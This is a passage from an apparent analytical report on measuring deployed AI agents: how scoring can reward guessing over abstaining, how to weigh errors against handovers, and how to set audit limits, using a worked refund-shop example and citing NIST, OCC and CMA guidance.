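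Accuracy on the same test counts for 10% of the index, and combining it with the hallucination rate creates an odd incentive, because that rate can rise as a model improves. Suppose a new version of Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered an extra 5% of the questions, all of which the old version had declined, and made no new errors. The higher accuracy would add 0.5 points to the index, but the hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75% and subtract 0.9 points. The index would fall by 0.4 points even though the model had improved.

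The net score doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 67 to 72. Artificial Analysis already publishes it, so it could replace both figures in the index.

Other evaluations still usually report task completion as the main result, so a developer that wants to lead those comparisons has more to gain from a lucky guess than from an honest "I don't know".

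## Combining the measures for a deployed system

A company has to use these measures to decide whether to launch an agent, how much to let it do and when to stop it. For some kinds of work, completion rate alone is enough to make these decisions.

### When completion rate is enough

Completion rate suits much coding work. An agent writes a change in a separate copy of the code, automated tests reject it if it doesn't work, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If an attempt and its tests cost $2 and a working change saves $60 of a developer's time, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 2/60, or 3.3%. The right error penalty is then almost zero, which is close to completion rate's penalty of zero.

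Cheap attempts also make it worth retrying after a failure. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, at a cost of at most $20. An agent that declined every task it was less than half sure of would give up that chance by not making the first attempt.

A person can also check the output. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants are widely adopted despite their imperfect reliability because a developer approves the output before it takes effect.

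This argument needs a checker that catches nearly every error. Let V be the value of a right result, c the cost of an attempt and its check, m the share of wrong results that the checker misses, and D the damage from each missed error. An attempt with probability p of being right is worthwhile if

p > (c + mD)/(V + mD)

If the tests miss 5% of wrong changes and each missed one costs $1,000, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 47%. Retrying doesn't solve the problem. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, about 17% of the changes that pass the tests will be wrong, and an agent that retries until a change passes will deliver a wrong one at that rate because it never abstains.

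The argument also weakens when checking takes a person's time. If reviewing each attempt takes $10 of a developer's time, the threshold is 20% even if the developer catches every error, and completion rate doesn't include that cost. The argument fails completely when an action takes effect before anyone checks it, as with a payment or a sent message. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

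### Weighted scores, limits and separate figures

When completion rate isn't enough, a company can combine several measures into one weighted score, maximise completion subject to limits on errors, or report each measure separately.

A weighted score works well when every outcome can be given a value on the same scale. The penalty score, for example, counts each error L times. The drawback is that a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another, even when the bad result should be unacceptable on its own.

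Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem for safety. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of three figures: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to reworded instructions and technical faults, and predictability, for which they use the Brier score. They calculate safety separately:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

They leave safety out of the average because rare severe violations would barely affect it, and they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. An agent that averages 0.80 on the other three figures and commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 0.99 and an average of 0.848 across all four. A second agent with no violations and an average of 0.79 on the other three would score 0.843 and rank lower.

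Their safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks. A company should therefore set a limit on the number of severe violations rather than on the safety score.

Limits have their own drawback, because an agent gets no credit for doing better than a limit requires. If the limit on errors is 4%, an agent with a 3.9% error rate and 90% completion ranks above one with a 0.5% error rate and 89% completion.

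*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) recommends reporting an agent's competence, restraint and resistance separately instead of combining them into one refusal score, and argues that raising one by lowering another is not an improvement. Separate figures help show what is wrong with an agent, but the rule against trade-offs is too strict for choosing between agents. System B made 140 fewer errors than system A but got 40 fewer tasks right, so under that rule B would not count as an improvement, even for payments.

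Buyers and managers can also fairly reply that they need one number because they have to pick one agent, and that without stated weights, each manager will apply different ones without saying so. Rabanser and colleagues partly accept this. They still average the other three figures to compare agents, but they advise users to change the weights and look at the individual measures.

The best compromise is to reject any agent that breaches a limit, then rank the rest by cost per case. The limits cover harms that the company won't accept in exchange for savings, and the cost per case gives managers a single number for comparing the remaining agents.

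### Three classes of refund decision

Refunds are a realistic example, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in Rabanser and colleagues' tests on τ-bench. Consider an online shop that receives 10,000 refund requests a month. For each request, an agent proposes a decision and states its confidence, and software either releases the decision or hands the case to staff. The proposed decision determines the class:

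- Small refunds return $100 or less to the card that paid.
- Refusals tell the customer that no refund is due.
- Other payouts are above $100 or go to a different card or account.

A refusal is a decision, not an abstention, because it gives the customer a final answer. A wrong refusal may also break the law. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, states that a business is responsible if its agent does something illegal.

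| | Small refunds | Refusals | Other payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a wrong decision | $45 | $125 | $2,000 |
| Cost of a handover | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Error penalty L | 8 | 24 | 399 |
| Confidence threshold | 88.9% | 96% | 99.75% |
| Break-even error rate | 11.1% | 4% | 0.25% |

Above the break-even error rate, the shop would save money by handing every case in the class to staff. Break-even is therefore the loosest sensible limit, and a shop that cares about its reputation may want a stricter one. For other payouts, the shop would need about 1,200 checked cases without an error to be 95% sure that the agent was below break-even, so it is simpler to have a person approve each payout.

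Monthly audits are practical for the first two classes. If reviewers check 100 released small refunds and find no more than 5 errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 11.1%. For refusals, the shop needs 200 cases with no more than 3 errors.

The same rule works in reverse for cases the agent hands over. If staff would have changed no more than 5 of 100 proposed small refunds, the proposals were right more than 88.9% of the time, and the shop should have released them. Many handed-over proposals will be right even if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. At 80% confidence, for example, the agent should hand over a small refund, although four out of five such proposals are right.

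### The full set of measures

| Measure | Data source | Review | Minimum sample | Limit | Action after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate: requests the agent settles correctly ÷ all requests | Shop's request log and audits | Monthly | The two audits below | None, but as high as the other limits allow | None |
| Selective risk: wrong decisions ÷ released decisions | Random audit of released decisions | Monthly | 100 small refunds, 200 refusals | 5 errors in 100, 3 in 200 | Audit again, and hand over the whole class if it fails twice |
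| Over-abstention: handovers where the agent should have acted | Staff decisions made without seeing the proposal | Monthly | 100 small refunds, 200 refusals | Staff must disagree with at least 6 in 100, 4 in 200 | Check calibration, then lower the cut-off |
| Calibration gap: average confidence − success rate | The same two audits, kept separate | Quarterly | 300 cases from each audit | 5 points for released cases, 10 for handovers | Recalibrate or move the cut-off |
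| Time to detect: first bad output to recognition | Planted errors that can't reach customers | Quarterly | 20 | 16 of 20 recognised within 7 days | Audit more, and check who reads the alerts |
| Recurrence rate: repeats ÷ chances to repeat since the fix | Test cases that contain the trigger | After each fix or model update | 149, for a failure that occurred in 2% of cases | No repeats | Reopen the fix |
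| Unapproved payouts: other payouts that no person approved | Payment log matched with approvals | Daily | Every payout | 0 | Cut off the agent's access to payments |
| Staff workload: handovers, approvals and audits | Staff queue | Weekly | Every case | 2,700 a month | Add staff, or lower the cut-off for small refunds |

If the agent fails a monthly audit, the shop should first run a second one, because a good agent will sometimes fail by chance. An agent that gets 3% of its small refunds wrong will pass the refund audit in 92% of months, and if it gets 1% of its refusals wrong, it will pass the refusal audit in 86% of months. The shop should still hand over doubtful refusals in the meantime, since a wrong refusal costs 25 times as much as a handover.

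The 20 planted errors are the smallest sample. If staff recognise 16 of them within a week, the true share could be from 58% to 92%, so the shop should also pool the results over a year. Planting more errors would give a quicker answer but take more staff time.

### What handovers cost

Every abstention makes work for someone. In a typical month, the agent might release 6,300 of the 7,000 small refunds and 1,400 of the 2,000 refusals. Staff then have 1,300 handovers and 1,000 other payouts to deal with. With the error rates above, the monthly costs are:

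| | Cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers and approvals | 2,300 | $11,500 |
| Audits of released decisions | 300 | $1,500 |
| Wrong small refunds | 189 | $8,505 |
| Wrong refusals | 14 | $1,750 |
| Total | | $23,255 |

The total is about $2.33 per request, excluding the price of the agent, compared with $5 if staff handled everything. The completion rate is only 75%. An agent that handed over fewer requests could raise it, but the shop would save money only if the avoided handovers would have cost more than the extra errors.

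A $5 handover is ten minutes of work at $30 an hour, so three people each working 150 hours a month on cases can handle 2,700 a month. The 2,600 cases in this example nearly fill that time. If a change to the agent adds 400 handovers a month, the backlog will grow by 300 cases a month, and after one month a new case will wait more than three days.

Overload also changes the right threshold. If overtime raises the cost of a handover to $10, the threshold for small refunds falls from 89% to 78%, and it is sensible to lower it. The same formula would lower the threshold for refusals from 96% to 92%, but the shop shouldn't make that change, because a customer's right to a refund doesn't depend on how busy the staff are.

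The other response to overload is for staff to spend less time on each case, which looks like a saving but leaves more errors uncorrected. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, cites a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of what they monitor. It also cites research finding that correct labels for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. In a refund business, customers complain about wrong refusals but rarely about refunds they weren't owed, so complaints can't replace the audits.

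### How each measure can be gamed

Someone with a target can usually improve a figure without improving the agent. Each of these tricks shows up in another figure:

| Measure | How to improve only the figure | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Guess instead of handing over | Selective risk |
| Selective risk | Hand over more cases | Over-abstention and staff workload |
| Over-abstention | Release doubtful cases | Selective risk |
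| Calibration gap | Report the average success rate as the confidence on every case | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Time to detect real failures | Search less | Planted errors |
| Time to detect planted errors | Plant only obvious ones | Complaints about errors that reviewers missed |
| Recurrence rate | Narrow the failure class | Error rate for the whole decision class |
| Recurrence rate | Hand over every similar case | Coverage within the failure class |
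| Unapproved payouts | Split a $180 refund into two of $90 | Total refunded per order |
| Staff workload | Approve cases without reading them | Planted errors among the approvals |

The easiest way to game the measures is to abstain more. If the shop's developers raise the cut-off for small refunds, the agent might release 4,000 a month instead of 6,300 and make 40 errors instead of 189. Selective risk falls from 3% to 1%, and the shop saves $6,705 on errors. But it pays $11,500 for 2,300 extra handovers. The agent would have been right on 93.5% of these, which is above the 88.9% threshold, so the shop should have released those refunds. An audit of 100 such handovers has only about a 37% chance of showing over-abstention, so the shop may need to combine several months of audits. Staff workload would nearly double, so it would show the change sooner.

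If the shop searches less, its recorded detection times get shorter, because it never finds the failures that take longest to notice. The shop can detect this problem by planting errors, since it then knows how many there are to find.

A team can also narrow a failure class from faulty goods to faulty headphones, fix that case and report no recurrences, even though the error rate for all refusals hardly changes.

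These checks work only if the company acts on both figures in a pair, and they can't reveal a failure that no measure covers. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues named two related dangers. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. The other is the habit of measuring whatever data are easiest to get. Rabanser and colleagues add that a company could use good reliability scores to justify deploying an agent too early, if it treats them as sufficient proof that the agent is safe.

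### Who should set limits and label outcomes

The people who are accountable for the damage should set the limits. In the shop, the head of customer service and the finance manager know what errors and handovers cost, and someone responsible for legal compliance should be able to veto the limit for refusals. The team that builds the agent can advise on what is achievable, but it benefits from loose limits. Everyone should agree on the limits before seeing the results, and record the reason for any later change.

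Labels matter even more, because nearly every figure depends on them. If the developers decide which refunds were wrong, they can make selective risk, calibration and recurrence all look better at once, and comparing those figures won't reveal it. Reviewers should report to someone other than the developers and shouldn't see the agent's confidence. In a small company without separate reviewers, staff from another team can check a sample.

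A language model can label more cases than people can for less money, but even a low rate of labelling errors matters when failures are rare. If the agent gets 1% of refusals wrong and the grader marks 2% of the correct refusals as wrong, the measured error rate will be about 3%, close to the 4% limit. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge safety violations and listed its reliability among the limitations of their study. The shop should have people check every refusal that the model marks as wrong and a random sample of the others.

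Outside auditors are the strongest protection against biased labels, though they cost more. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given how many compliance failures there were. For high-stakes agents, an outside auditor should at least relabel a sample and check that the reported figures match the raw records.

### Official guidance on monitoring

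Public bodies have begun to publish advice on monitoring deployed AI, but it leaves companies to set most of the numbers. In three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no trusted standards for doing it. Participants wanted performance baselines and thresholds for how far a system could depart from them before someone had to act. They had not settled who should monitor, how often, or how to divide the work between software and people.

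US bank examiners have a more specific framework. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) covers uses of "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI, including payments and customer service. It advises that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

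According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also lists reversibility as a factor in classifying risk, and suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This supports using an average for cost and a separate limit for unapproved payouts. The framework separates oversight of an agent from assurance, which includes internal audit and independent challenge. It isn't binding, and it leaves banks to match their thresholds to each use.

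*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It recommends checking that monitors work, using outside auditors, and scoring the severity of both incidents and near misses. Near misses would be a useful addition to the shop's measures, because a month with no unapproved payouts is less reassuring if the software blocked 30 attempts than if it blocked none.

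In Britain, the CMA's guidance includes a scenario about refund requests, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Under the guidance, businesses should monitor their agents regularly, keep suitable human oversight and act quickly if a failure could break consumer law. More detailed American guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists monitoring and collecting evidence among the areas for future work.
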